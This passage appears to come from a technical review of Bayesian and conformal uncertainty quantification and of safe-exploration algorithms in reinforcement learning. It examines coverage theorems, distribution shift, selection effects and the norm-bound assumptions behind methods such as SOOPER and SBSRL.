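A more basic problem is that a flexible model's posterior can be inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't concentrate on the truth as data accumulate. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman recall that in their earlier work on yes-or-no outcomes, natural priors generally, but not always, gave consistent estimates.

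Coverage is easier to establish for a single summary of a function than for the whole function. *The Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* (Bickel and Kleijn, 2012) proves that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem can hold for one parameter of interest inside a flexible model, given a suitable prior. *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors* (Baek and Papagiannouli, 2024) gives intervals for weighted averages of an unknown function. In the limit, these intervals have at least the stated coverage, even in some cases where the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails. This result requires assumptions about smoothness and how the prior fits the likelihood.

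Yoo and Ghosal (2016), in *Bayesian mode and maximum estimation and accelerated rates of contraction*, prove high asymptotic coverage for a curve's maximum and its location when the curve is smooth and has one clear peak. They model the curve with splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces. These results are encouraging for an agent that needs only one number, such as the expected cost of a policy, but their conditions would have to be checked for that number and model.

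### Coverage theorems for neural networks

One way to restore coverage is to inflate the credible ball. In the example with coefficients of size 2/i, doubling the radius would be enough. Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, prove that a similar correction works for a last-layer posterior. They train the network on half of the data and use the other half to compute the posterior over the last layer's weights. If r is the radius of the ball with 1 − α of the posterior probability, the inflated ball has radius

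L × log³(n) × r

For any δ, there is a constant L for which the inflated ball has coverage of at least 1 − δ in the limit of large n, uniformly over a class of functions with known smoothness. The theorem is not a finite-sample guarantee, because it does not give the value of L or the sample size at which the limit becomes a good approximation.

With L = 1 and natural logarithms, the factor is about 330 at n = 1,000 and 1,270 at n = 50,000. The original radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate. For a function of one variable with smoothness 1, the theorem's bound on the radius falls like n^(−1/3). At that rate, the inflated radius grows until n is about 8,100, and at a million observations it is only a fifth smaller than at a thousand. Franssen and Szabó explain that the log³(n) factor compensates for existing bounds on network error that may be loose, so a much smaller factor may be enough.

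Their experiments support this and show that some inflation is necessary. They fitted ordinary networks to two test functions at four sample sizes, with 1,000 repetitions each.

| Factor applied to the radius | Coverage at n = 1,000 | Coverage at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| √log(n) | 89.3% and 83.4% | 92.8% and 0.3% |
| log(n) | 95.1% and 93.4% | 100% and 100% |

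Without inflation, the ball did not contain the true function in any run. The average distance from the posterior mean to the truth was two to four times the radius. For one function this ratio increased with the sample size, so the √log(n) factor worked fairly well at 1,000 observations but failed at 50,000. The log(n) factor worked well for both functions, but two functions of one variable are weak evidence that it would work for an agent's dynamics.

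The theorem also requires uniformly distributed inputs, Gaussian noise with a known variance, and a sparse network trained close to the best possible fit. The outputs of the last hidden layer must be nearly uncorrelated functions. Otherwise, one could add a final hidden layer with a single unit that leaves a non-negative prediction unchanged, and the posterior would then cover only one adjustable number and be far too confident. The experiments did not enforce sparsity or the condition on the last hidden layer, so they show the method working in a setting the proof does not cover.

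The distance here is also averaged over inputs. A network that is wrong by 1 on 1% of inputs and right everywhere else is only 0.1 from the truth. That can be acceptable for prediction, but an unsafe action may fall in the 1%. Franssen and Szabó also tested coverage for the largest error at any input, though they prove no theorem for it. The uninflated bands again had zero coverage, and bands inflated by the log(n) factor had between 94.6% and 100%.

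Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, put a distribution on all the weights instead. They study the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to

exp( −λ × average squared error ) × prior

This posterior equals the ordinary posterior for Gaussian noise of variance n/(2λ), but it can also be used when the noise distribution is unknown. For networks with one hidden layer, a ball inflated by a factor of log(n) provably reaches the stated coverage when n is large enough.

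Bieringer and colleagues set the radius of this ball from the spread of the weights rather than the functions, because very different weights can produce the same function. They describe coverage for Bayesian neural networks as a longstanding open problem. The resulting ball can be very wide. Suppose a network has 30 weights with a typical size of 0.5, the theorem's bound on each weight is 1, and the ball is centred on zero weights. The radius is then about 15 before inflation, which is useless for a function known to lie between −1 and 1. Their proof that credible balls shrink at a near-optimal rate applies to the ordinary ball, not to this wider one.

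The theorem's posterior may also be much flatter than the one Bayes' rule would give. Bieringer and colleagues give an explicit λ for their bound on prediction error. For functions between −1 and 1, it corresponds to a noise variance of at least 96, and the coverage theorem uses at most half that λ. The coverage theorem would not apply to a designer who used the ordinary posterior for precise measurements.

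### When the model is wrong

These theorems assume that the model can represent the truth, or come close enough as it grows. A misspecified model cannot, and more data can then make the posterior more confident in a wrong answer. The posterior concentrates on the model that predicts the data best, however far that model is from the truth. If one wrong model has an average log-likelihood 0.01 higher per observation than another, its likelihood after 1,000 observations is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high.

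Suppose a position sensor reads 0.1 metres too far on average, but the model assumes that its errors average zero. With a flat prior and a noise standard deviation of 1 metre, the 95% credible interval contains the true position with a probability of about 94% after 10 measurements, 83% after 100, 11% after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000, because it narrows around a value that is 0.1 metres off. The flat prior would be harmless here if the sensor were unbiased, so the fault lies entirely in the likelihood.

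A wrong likelihood can also make coverage permanently wrong. If software records every measurement four times and the model treats the copies as independent, the posterior standard deviation is half what it should be. A 95% interval then contains the truth only 67% of the time, at any sample size. Intervals can also be too wide, and Deliu and Liseo report critics' warnings about errors in both directions. In a small simulation by Bieringer and colleagues, with two parameters and 200 observations, every credible set contained the truth in all 100 repetitions. Their setting λ = n corresponds to a noise variance of 0.5, while the true variance was 0.01. This mismatch probably explains much of the excess coverage.

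As the biased measurements accumulate, the posterior draws become more similar, so a fallback rule based on differences between them stays off. A larger network can fit more complicated dynamics, but the constant sensor error would remain because it is present in all the training data.

A larger network also makes the posterior depend more on the prior, because the data leave more details unsettled. A smaller network reduces this dependence but is more likely to exclude the truth. Designers can look for a compromise, but neither choice automatically gives the claimed coverage.

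### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept these calculations and deny that they reveal a fault in the posterior. A 95% posterior probability does not imply 95% coverage when θ = 4. Coverage at a fixed truth averages over datasets the agent did not see, and it holds θ fixed even though the agent does not know its value.

Coverage can also be a poor guide to a particular case. Suppose a sensor works in a precise mode half of the time and an imprecise mode the other half, and reports which one it used. A procedure whose intervals contain the truth 100% of the time in precise mode and 90% in imprecise mode has 95% coverage overall, but someone who knows the sensor was in imprecise mode should not have 95% confidence in the interval. The posterior avoids this mistake because it conditions on the actual data.

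If the prior is well founded, coverage averaged over it is also the quantity that matters. If the true values of θ for 10,000 cars follow the Gaussian prior in the worked example, the 95% credible intervals will miss about 500 of them. About 27 cars will have values more than 3 from zero, and the intervals will miss at least 16 of those on average, but nobody can tell in advance which cars they are. The 95% also holds among cars with the same data. If many cars have a measurement of 6, about 95% of them will have a true value within 1.386 of 3. An owner who knows only that measurement has no reason to prefer a different probability.

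This is a complete answer to the charge that the posterior is incoherent or breaks its own promise. It doesn't turn the posterior into a guarantee for every environment in a class, which is what the safety definition requires. Some institutions insist on that kind of protection. Deliu and Liseo point to clinical trials monitored by the US Food and Drug Administration, which must control error rates over repeated trials even when their design is Bayesian. (They favour conformal prediction as a way to correct Bayesian prediction intervals.)

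*Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) keeps the posterior but recalibrates the sets built from it, so that they contain the true parameter as often as claimed, whatever its value and whatever the prior. The recalibration needs enough examples, and they must represent the real relationship between parameters and data. If the prior is also right, the sets are smaller on average than others with the same coverage.

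The Bayesian argument therefore depends on how good the prior is. An engineer with thousands of cars can compare the prior with measured values of θ, but a designer with one car and a Gaussian prior on network weights can't. Freedman advises Bayesians to be cautious in infinite-dimensional problems unless they are convinced of the fine details of their priors. In the example based on his model, setting the prior standard deviations to half their correct values reduced coverage from 95% to almost zero.

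## Why is coverage harder in reinforcement learning than in prediction?

The coverage calculations so far assumed that a fixed process produces the data. A weather forecaster can rely on that, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. A reinforcement learning agent acts on its predictions, and its actions determine which states it meets next. It also searches for policies that look good under its model, and it needs many predictions in a row to hold. Serious harm is usually rare, so the agent has few examples of the outcome that matters most.

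### The policy changes the data

Suppose an engineer checks a car's error bands on data from its current policy. The bands contain the next position 97% of the time on dry road and 57% of the time on ice, and the car spends 5% of its time on ice. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%. The agent then learns a faster route that puts the car on ice half the time. Coverage falls to 77%, even though the bands have not changed.

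Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this kind of change feedback covariate shift. They define it in three steps:

1. The training inputs come from one distribution, and each outcome depends on its input through a fixed relationship.
2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs, for example because the agent fits a model to them and computes a policy from it.
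3. The next input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome follows the same fixed relationship as before.

In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs are independent of the training data. In reinforcement learning, a chance error in the training data affects both the model and where the agent uses it. If a few measurements happen to overstate the grip of ice, the model is too confident about ice and the policy steers towards it.

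An agent repeats these steps many times. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) tested the repeated version with a Gaussian process that preferred new data points where its posterior variance was high, much as an exploring agent might. They built intervals with conformal prediction, which sets the width from a model's errors on held-out data. Averaged over 350 random seeds, the standard method lost coverage, as did two variants designed for other kinds of shift. A method that reweights the held-out errors by the agent's choice probabilities kept its coverage.

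Reweighting data can't supply information that the data lacks. When Fannjiang and colleagues used a neural network to design virus proteins, more than 17% of the designs got an infinitely wide prediction set at the strongest optimisation setting. Those designs were too far from the training data for the network's errors on that data to be informative about them.

The problem becomes circular when people react to the agent. In an example from *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), a pedestrian may decide not to cross if a car accelerates, so data from a slow car no longer describe what pedestrians will do. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the same point about error thresholds, which are valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data.

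Even extra caution can cause a distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies a controller whose added safety margin changes how others behave. Suppose 95% of pedestrians stay within 1 metre of their predicted path when the car leaves no margin, and that this distance grows by half a metre for every metre of margin. The car measures 1 metre and adopts it as its margin, but now needs 1.5 metres. It adopts 1.5 and needs 1.75. The margins approach 2 metres, but any margin below 2 metres is too small to cover 95% of pedestrians.

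The process converges here because each correction is half the size of the last. If each were 1.2 times the last, the margins would grow without limit. Binny and Dixit prove convergence under a condition that prevents such growth by limiting how strongly the margin and other people's behaviour respond to each other. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes eventual convergence from coverage after every policy update, and a safety guarantee that applies from the first episode needs coverage after every update.

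An exact posterior needs no correction for the agent's choice of data. Write hₜ for everything the agent has recorded up to its choice at step t. The probability of the dataset is a product over steps:

p(D | θ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ)

The policy can depend on the whole history, but it depends on the unknown θ only through that history. Its factors therefore cancel between the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. Prinster and colleagues factorise the probability of the data in the same way, but in their conformal weights the outcome factors cancel and the choice factors remain. This is convenient because, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, the user already knows the choice factors.

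The cancellation fails if choices depend on information missing from the data. If a human driver takes over whenever she sees ice that the sensors miss, the log will contain misleadingly few skids. The model must also represent how pedestrians react to the car.

Adaptive data collection can change a posterior's coverage at a fixed true value, even when the posterior is exact. Suppose an agent keeps measuring the difference between two actions until its 95% credible interval excludes zero. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, it will eventually stop even if the true difference is exactly zero, so coverage at that value is 0%. Average coverage over the prior is still 95%, because the proof in the previous section holds however the agent collects its data.

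### Optimisation finds the underestimates

Suppose an agent considers 20 policies, all of which break the safety limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 such policies, it is 99.4%. To keep it below 5% with 20 policies, each policy's chance of looking safe would have to fall to 0.25%.

A policy search may compare millions of candidates. Similar policies share most of their errors, so the effective number of independent tests is smaller, though hard to estimate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that choosing the most aggressively optimised policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk is underestimated. A guarantee that holds for each policy separately therefore doesn't extend to the one the agent selects.

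They also show how quickly optimisation can lead to violations. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 tokens and learned from feedback after each round. Some proposals broke the task's feasibility rules, and without risk control the share that did soon rose above 80%. The feedback came from the true test function, so the rise was not due to a planner exploiting a faulty model.

The single-network version of Deep PILCO was such a case, because its optimiser planned around late predictions that were effectively noise. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, report a related problem with safety costs. Their agent plans three steps ahead in a learned model and uses an ensemble of five networks to predict later costs. They tested three ways of combining the five predictions into a training target. Taking the lowest prediction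 underestimated costs and led to dangerous violations. Taking the highest overestimated costs and made the agent perform worse, while the average avoided both extremes.

Taking the lowest of five predictions by itself favors underestimates. If each network independently had a 5% chance of missing a hazard, the lowest prediction would miss it 23% of the time. However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about planning, because the agent's policy was trained on the same cost estimates and could also have exploited them.

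A correct posterior needs no adjustment for selection. It gives the probability that a policy is unsafe given all the data, including everything the agent used to choose that policy. If this probability is 1% for the chosen policy, it is 1% however many alternatives the agent rejected.

Suppose ten policies have true costs that vary independently around a known mean with standard deviation 1, and the estimates of those costs have independent errors of the same size. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 2.18 below the mean, but that policy's true cost will be only about 1.09 below. The posterior mean moves each estimate halfway back to the known mean, which is exactly the right correction. If the agent assumed that true costs varied with a standard deviation of 10, it would barely move the estimates and would expect a cost 2.15 below the mean. Protection against selection therefore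 depends on the prior, and a more thorough search makes an error in the prior more harmful.

### Every step has to hold

If a band misses the true next state even once, the agent can reach a state its plan did not allow for. With 95% coverage at each of 100 independent steps, the probability that every band contains the true next state is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A union bound avoids the independence assumption by adding up the failure probabilities. Keeping the total at 5% then requires 99.95% coverage at each step, since each may fail with probability at most 0.05/100.

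For Gaussian errors, raising coverage from 95% to 99.95% only requires extending the bands from 1.96 to 3.48 standard deviations on each side of the mean. If the error distribution is unknown, the main difficulty is getting enough data. With N held-out errors, conformal prediction at 95% uses the kth smallest as its threshold, where k is 0.95(N + 1) rounded up. The threshold is finite only if k is at most N, which requires at least 19 held-out errors at 95% and 1,999 at 99.95%.

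Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the union bound by recording only the largest error on each trajectory. The resulting error band covers a whole new trajectory with the stated probability, as long as the policy and environment stay the same, and 19 trajectories are enough for a finite 95% band. But the band must be wide enough at every point to cover the largest error anywhere on the trajectory.

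Errors also accumulate from step to step. Suppose a model adds a new error of 1 millimetre at each step and the dynamics magnify existing errors by 5%. After 100 steps the prediction can be off by 2.6 metres. If the dynamics instead shrank errors by 10%, the total would stay below 1 centimetre. An engineer can therefore infer little about a model's accuracy over an episode from its accuracy one step ahead without knowing how the system amplifies errors.

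Safety limits on short plans have a similar weakness. Latyshev and colleagues note that a planner that is allowed one violation in each three-step plan could accumulate about 70 violations over a 200-step episode.

With a correct posterior, an agent can estimate the probability that a whole trajectory is safe, without a union bound. It simulates complete trajectories, keeping one posterior draw fixed throughout each one, and calculates the share that stay safe. This accounts for dependence between steps if the posterior captures it correctly. If one unknown tyre property determines whether all 100 bands hold, 95% coverage at each step can mean 95% coverage for the whole path. Proofs that must hold for a fixed environment instead use bands that are valid at all states simultaneously.

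### Harm is too rare to measure

Suppose an agent completes n = 100 independent episodes under a fixed policy without causing harm, and let p be the probability of harm in an episode. A convenient prior for p is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which has mean a/(a + b). After the n episodes, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n).

Beta(1, 1) treats all values of p as equally likely. Beta(0.01, 1) has a mean of about 1%, but puts 87% of its probability on values below one in a million. A frequentist upper bound uses no prior. It is the value of p at which 100 harmless episodes would have a 5% probability, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05.

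| After 100 harmless episodes | Mean probability of harm | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.98% | 2.92% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) prior | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| Frequentist bound, no prior | none | 2.95% |

The two Bayesian upper bounds differ by a factor of nearly 900, even though both posteriors are exact. With the second prior, the upper bound is below the mean because a small probability of much larger values raises the mean. If the true probability of harm were 1%, the agent would complete 100 episodes without harm 37% of the time, and the second bound would then be too low by a factor of about 300.

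The data hardly distinguish between small values of p, so more careful inference would not settle the disagreement. A policy with p = 0.1% completes 100 episodes without harm with probability 90%, and a policy with p = 0.0001% does so with probability 99.99%. The first policy is a thousand times as dangerous, but 100 harmless episodes are only 1.1 times as likely under the second.

A correct posterior handles rare harm only if its prior on rare events is well founded. Accident records from thousands of similar cars could supply such a prior. A Gaussian prior on network weights also implies a prior on the accident probability p, but it would be a coincidence if that prior matched real accident rates. Learned cost models are also trained on few harmful examples. Latyshev and colleagues found that a large imbalance between safe and unsafe transitions slowed cost learning and made early cost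 predictions too optimistic.

Without a prior, an engineer needs many more episodes. To certify that p is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires 2,995 harmless independent episodes. At ten minutes each, that is about 500 hours. A test designed to allow one harmful episode needs about 4,700 episodes. These counts apply to a single fixed policy under fixed conditions. An agent that updates its policy after every episode could complete 2,995 harmless episodes and have tested its latest policy only once.

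## What do the proofs of safe exploration assume?

Proofs of safe exploration bound the error of the agent's dynamics model at every state and action. A policy that is safe in every model within that bound is also safe in the real environment, so there is no need to test each new policy. To get the bound, the designer must know beforehand how complicated the dynamics can be. The agent also needs at least one safe policy before it starts. Researchers have proved such bounds for Gaussian processes, but not for the network ensembles they use on larger tasks.

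### From a norm bound to an error band

Let z be a state-action pair and f(z) the true expected next state. The designer supplies a prior mean μ(z), such as a simulator's prediction, and a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are related. The kernel also defines a space of functions and a norm, which measures how large and wiggly each function is. The central assumption is that, for each component of the state, f − μ lies in this space and its norm is at most a known bound B.

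Writing g for f − μ, the assumption implies two inequalities:

|g(z)| ≤ B √k(z, z)

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ B √( k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′) )

The popular squared exponential kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the inputs divided by a chosen length scale. With B = 2, the prior mean is off by at most 2, and its error changes by at most 0.2 over a tenth of a length scale. At the edge of an ice patch, the error might change by 1 over that distance, which would require B to be about 10, and no finite B allows a sudden jump.

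Gaussian process regression turns the data into a posterior mean μₙ and standard deviation σₙ. A theorem from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), which Vignola and colleagues extend to several state components, then gives the error band. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|μₙ(z) − f(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

for every component, every input z and every episode n, where

βₙ = B + √( 2(Γₙ + 1 + ln(d/δ)) )

Here d is the number of state components, and Γₙ is the maximum information gain, a measure of how much the observations so far could have reduced the uncertainty about f. With B = 2, Γₙ = 10, d = 4 and δ = 0.05, βₙ is about 7.5. An ordinary 95% credible interval uses 1.96 instead, so the band is almost four times as wide.

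The theorem guarantees coverage for a fixed f whose norm is at most B. The calculation uses a posterior, but the theorem does not assume that the true dynamics were drawn from the prior. For common kernels such as the squared exponential, a function drawn from the prior has infinite norm with probability 1, so it would violate the bound.

The band also solves two problems from the previous section. It holds however the agent chose its data, and it holds at all inputs simultaneously, so the agent can search through a million policies without using up any more of δ. In each episode, the agent:

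1. fits the Gaussian process and computes the band;
2. rules out every policy whose expected cost exceeds d, now meaning the safety budget, in at least one model inside the band;
3. runs one of the remaining policies and adds the new data.

If the true dynamics lie inside the band, no unsafe policy survives step 2. As the data narrow the band, more policies pass.

### From SafeOpt to ActSafe

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this idea to tune a few parameters. It starts from a setting the designer knows is safe. Suppose performance must stay above 0 and cannot change by more than 2 per unit of the parameter. If the lower edge of the band is 3 at one setting, every setting within 1.5 units is safe to try. Wendl and colleagues write that methods of this kind have succeeded on real systems, but that they handle only a few parameters and typically ignore how one action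 affects later states.

Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to reinforcement learning with continuous states. They used a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling, to identify states from which a controller can reliably return to rest. According to Wendl and colleagues, the method needs a manual reset at every time step and a grid over the states. With 100 points per dimension, a four-dimensional grid has 100 million points.

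ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) works with policies and cost budgets in continuous environments. It first explores only for information, using policies that pass the worst-case test, and then optimises reward. Its reward guarantee therefore covers only the final policy, and performance during exploration can be arbitrarily poor. Finding the worst model inside the band is also generally intractable, and Vignola and colleagues note that practical versions use heuristics at this step and lose the guarantee. Two theorems from 2026 replace the worst case with something an agent can compute.

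### SOOPER: a fallback and a running total

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, adds up costs during each episode and switches to a cautious fallback policy before the budget runs out. Its safety theorem assumes that:

- the environment adds independent Gaussian noise to each next state;
- the dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known rates;
- the dynamics have a norm of at most a known B;
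- the model is well calibrated, so with probability at least 1 − δ its bands contain the true dynamics at every state and action in every episode;
- the fallback meets the budget in every model that is plausible before learning starts (the assumption also limits its cost from later states).

Under these conditions, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

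Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 10, the car has incurred a cost of 4, and the estimate for the next action is 5. The total is 9, so the car takes the action. The action costs 2, which brings the cost so far to 6. The estimate for the next action is 4.5, making the total 10.5, so the car switches to the fallback for the rest of the episode. The switch is safe because the earlier estimate of 5 included the worst expected cost of following the fallback from the next state.

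To avoid searching for the worst model, Wendl and colleagues compute this estimate with the mean model and add a penalty of λ‖σₙ‖ to the cost at every step. The theorem sets

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √d) × β/σ

where γ is the discount factor, σ the standard deviation of the noise, d again the number of state components, and C the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum of the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.9, d = 4, β = 7.5 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 2,000. A model uncertainty of 0.001 then adds 2 to the predicted cost of a step that can really cost no more than 1. Reducing the uncertainty at a single input to 0.001 takes around 10,000 measurements there. An agent with this λ would be safe under the theorem's assumptions, but would rarely leave its fallback. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues varied λ as an ordinary setting. Larger values kept the agent within its budget more consistently,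 and smaller ones earned more reward.

A second theorem bounds SOOPER's cumulative regret over N episodes by a constant times Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is again the maximum information gain. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode shrinks to zero because the agent uses its fallback less and less.

### SBSRL: one constraint for each sampled model

Vignola and colleagues replace the worst case with a finite set of models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process prior before learning starts. In each episode it clips them to the current error band, then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets a tightened budget in all M models. The policy must also visit enough uncertain states to keep the agent learning.

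The proof requires at least one of the M functions to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics at every input. To allow for the remaining error, the agent reduces its budget by

Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x × T² C_max / σ_w

where d_x is the number of state components, T the number of steps in an episode, C_max the highest possible cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. An error of ζ in every component shifts the expected next state by at most ζ√d_x. Dividing by σ_w gives the size of this shift relative to the noise, which bounds how much it can change the distribution of next states. Such a change can happen at each of the T steps, and each one can alter the remaining cost by at most T × C_max.

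The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise and a known norm bound B. It also assumes that some policy stays below the budget by a margin larger than Δ_ζ in every model that B allows at the start. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that passes all M tests has a true expected cost within the budget, in every episode. One δ covers the chance that the error band fails, and the other covers the chance that none of the samples is close enough.

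The required number of samples is

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp(−d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ))) )

The inner exponential is a lower bound on the probability p that one draw is close enough. In it, exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a draw for one component stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere, and exp(−B²/2) accounts for true dynamics that differ from the prior mean. The components are independent, so their probabilities multiply, which puts d_x in the exponent. The probability that none of the M draws is close enough is (1 − p)ᴹ, and requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula. The table uses δ = 0.05 and, for illustration, φ = 3.

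| State components | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | about 440 | about 5,400 |
| 2 | about 3,300 | about 66,000 | about 9.8 million |
| 4 | about 3.6 million | about 1.5 billion | about 3 × 10¹³ |
| 7 | about 1.3 × 10¹¹ | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 × 10²³ |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because φ = 3 is too low for realistic episodes. For example, with four state components, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a safety margin of 0.5, ζ must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a draw is that close to the prior mean at a single input is about two in a million, so φ is at least 13. With B = 2, the formula then requires more than 10²⁶ samples.

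Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments, as did an earlier ActSafe study. With B = 2 and φ = 3, the formula guarantees only an 18% probability that at least one of 30 samples is close to the true dynamics for one state component, and 0.14% for two. They describe the formula as a conservative worst-case bound for a very general class of problems, and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. This is plausible because a policy can be safe even if no sample matches the true dynamics everywhere, but the evidence for safety with 30 samples is experimental.

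A further theorem is that SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous chain of safe policies. An agent that starts with a safe route to the left of an obstacle may therefore never discover a better safe route to the right, because every route in between hits the obstacle.

### Where the neural networks come in

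Both groups switch to ensembles of neural networks for larger tasks, because exact Gaussian process computation grows with the cube of the number of observations. The norm bound implies that a Gaussian process model is well calibrated, but an ensemble's calibration is an additional assumption that no known property of the networks guarantees. Vignola and colleagues state that their ensemble version is a heuristic that the theorems do not cover, and that nothing guarantees that a network will be close to the true dynamics.

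The experiments were as follows.

| Experiment | Model | Runs | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSRL, pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process, 30 samples | 5 seeds | ActSafe; a version that checks only the mean model | SBSRL stayed within budget; the mean-only version broke it on both tasks |
| SBSRL, five simulated tasks | 5 networks | 25 per task | SOOPER; MBPO, which has no added caution; a mean-only version | SBSRL stayed within budget; MBPO broke it on some tasks |
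| SBSRL, real race car | 5 networks | 3 seeds, 75 episodes each | A mean-only version | SBSRL stayed within budget; the mean-only version had higher costs |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks with altered dynamics | Network ensemble | 5 seeds | SAILR, another safe-exploration method; CRPO and a primal-dual method, which do not guarantee safety while learning | SOOPER stayed within budget on every task and matched or beat the reward of any other method that did |
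| SOOPER, real race car | Network ensemble | 5 seeds | Its own fallback policy | SOOPER stayed within budget and earned about twice the fallback's reward |

Even the Gaussian process experiments did not follow the theory exactly. The main runs drew each transition independently instead of sampling whole functions, and the proof does not cover independent draws. In a separate comparison, the version that sampled whole functions from the prior also had no violations. The planner used fixed penalties to discourage violations, whereas the theorem assumes the agent solves the constrained problem.

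On the race car, cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with tyres. SBSRL's budget of 15 allowed light contact. The car ran at 60 control steps a second and its motors and sensors had delays, so the model's 45 inputs included several past measurements. Before learning online, SBSRL trained on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. SOOPER's fallback came from a physics simulator in the experiment in the table, and from 25,000 recorded transitions in a second experiment, which also stayed within budget.

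The comparisons with mean-only versions are the most informative because they isolate the effect of enforcing safety across several models. They are good evidence that using the disagreement between models prevents violations, but weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. Three safe runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, as noted earlier, and five safe runs with a rate as high as 45%. For the 25 runs per task, the limit would be 11% if the runs were independent, but they shared five offline starting points. Staying within budget also does not show that the bands contained the true dynamics, because a band can miss them where the error adds no cost.

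### Can a designer know B?

The theorems need the norm bound B even for Gaussian processes, and data cannot provide an upper limit on the norm. Suppose an agent has exact measurements at −1 and 1, and both match the prior mean. With the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, a function that fits both measurements can still differ from the prior mean at 0 by up to 1.19 if its norm is 2, and by up to 2.97 if its norm is 5. More measurements would narrow the gaps between data points, but a function with a large enough norm could still have a dangerous bump between them. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler et al., 2024) calls the norm bound a central obstacle to using such methods in practice.

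Vignola and colleagues reply that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can be certified without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. They also point out that B only has to cover the difference between the real system and the prior mean, so it can be small if the prior mean is an accurate simulator. This is a good answer to a general objection to assumptions, but an engineer still has to find a value for B, and comparing the simulator with reality at a few thousand points does not bound the norm of their difference elsewhere.

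Choosing a very large B makes the assumption more likely to hold but the theorem less useful. In SBSRL, raising B from 2 to 3 with four state components multiplies the required number of samples by about 22,000. A larger B also enlarges the set of models in which the starting policy must be safe. With B = 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1 metre, that set includes models in which the car's next position is 2 metres from the prediction at every step. Few, if any, policies other than staying far from every obstacle would be safe in all of them.

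An agent could also start with a small B and raise it when the data contradict it. That can work for reward, where an early mistake only adds to regret, but for safety the agent may not discover that B is too small until it has an accident.

Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm bound with a bound on how fast the function can change. Engineers may find this easier to judge, since they often have some idea of how much a small change in throttle can affect speed. But finite data still cannot confirm this bound, and Wendl and colleagues already assume it in addition to B.

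### Bounds for very wide networks

Some theorems give error bands for neural networks, including those for the contextual bandit algorithms NeuralUCB (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) and Neural Thompson sampling (Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Their proofs assume networks so wide that training barely changes any single weight. The output is then almost linear in the weights, and its gradient at the initial weights acts as a fixed list of features. Regression on those features is equivalent to Gaussian process regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel, so the same kind of error band follows.

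These proofs require the network's width to grow polynomially with the number of observations. If width grew as the sixth power, 100 observations would require a trillion units per layer. The networks in the experiments were far narrower. At the widths the proofs require, the features also stay almost fixed during training, although learning useful features is a main reason to choose a neural network over a Gaussian process. The proofs still assume that the reward function satisfies a norm bound like B.

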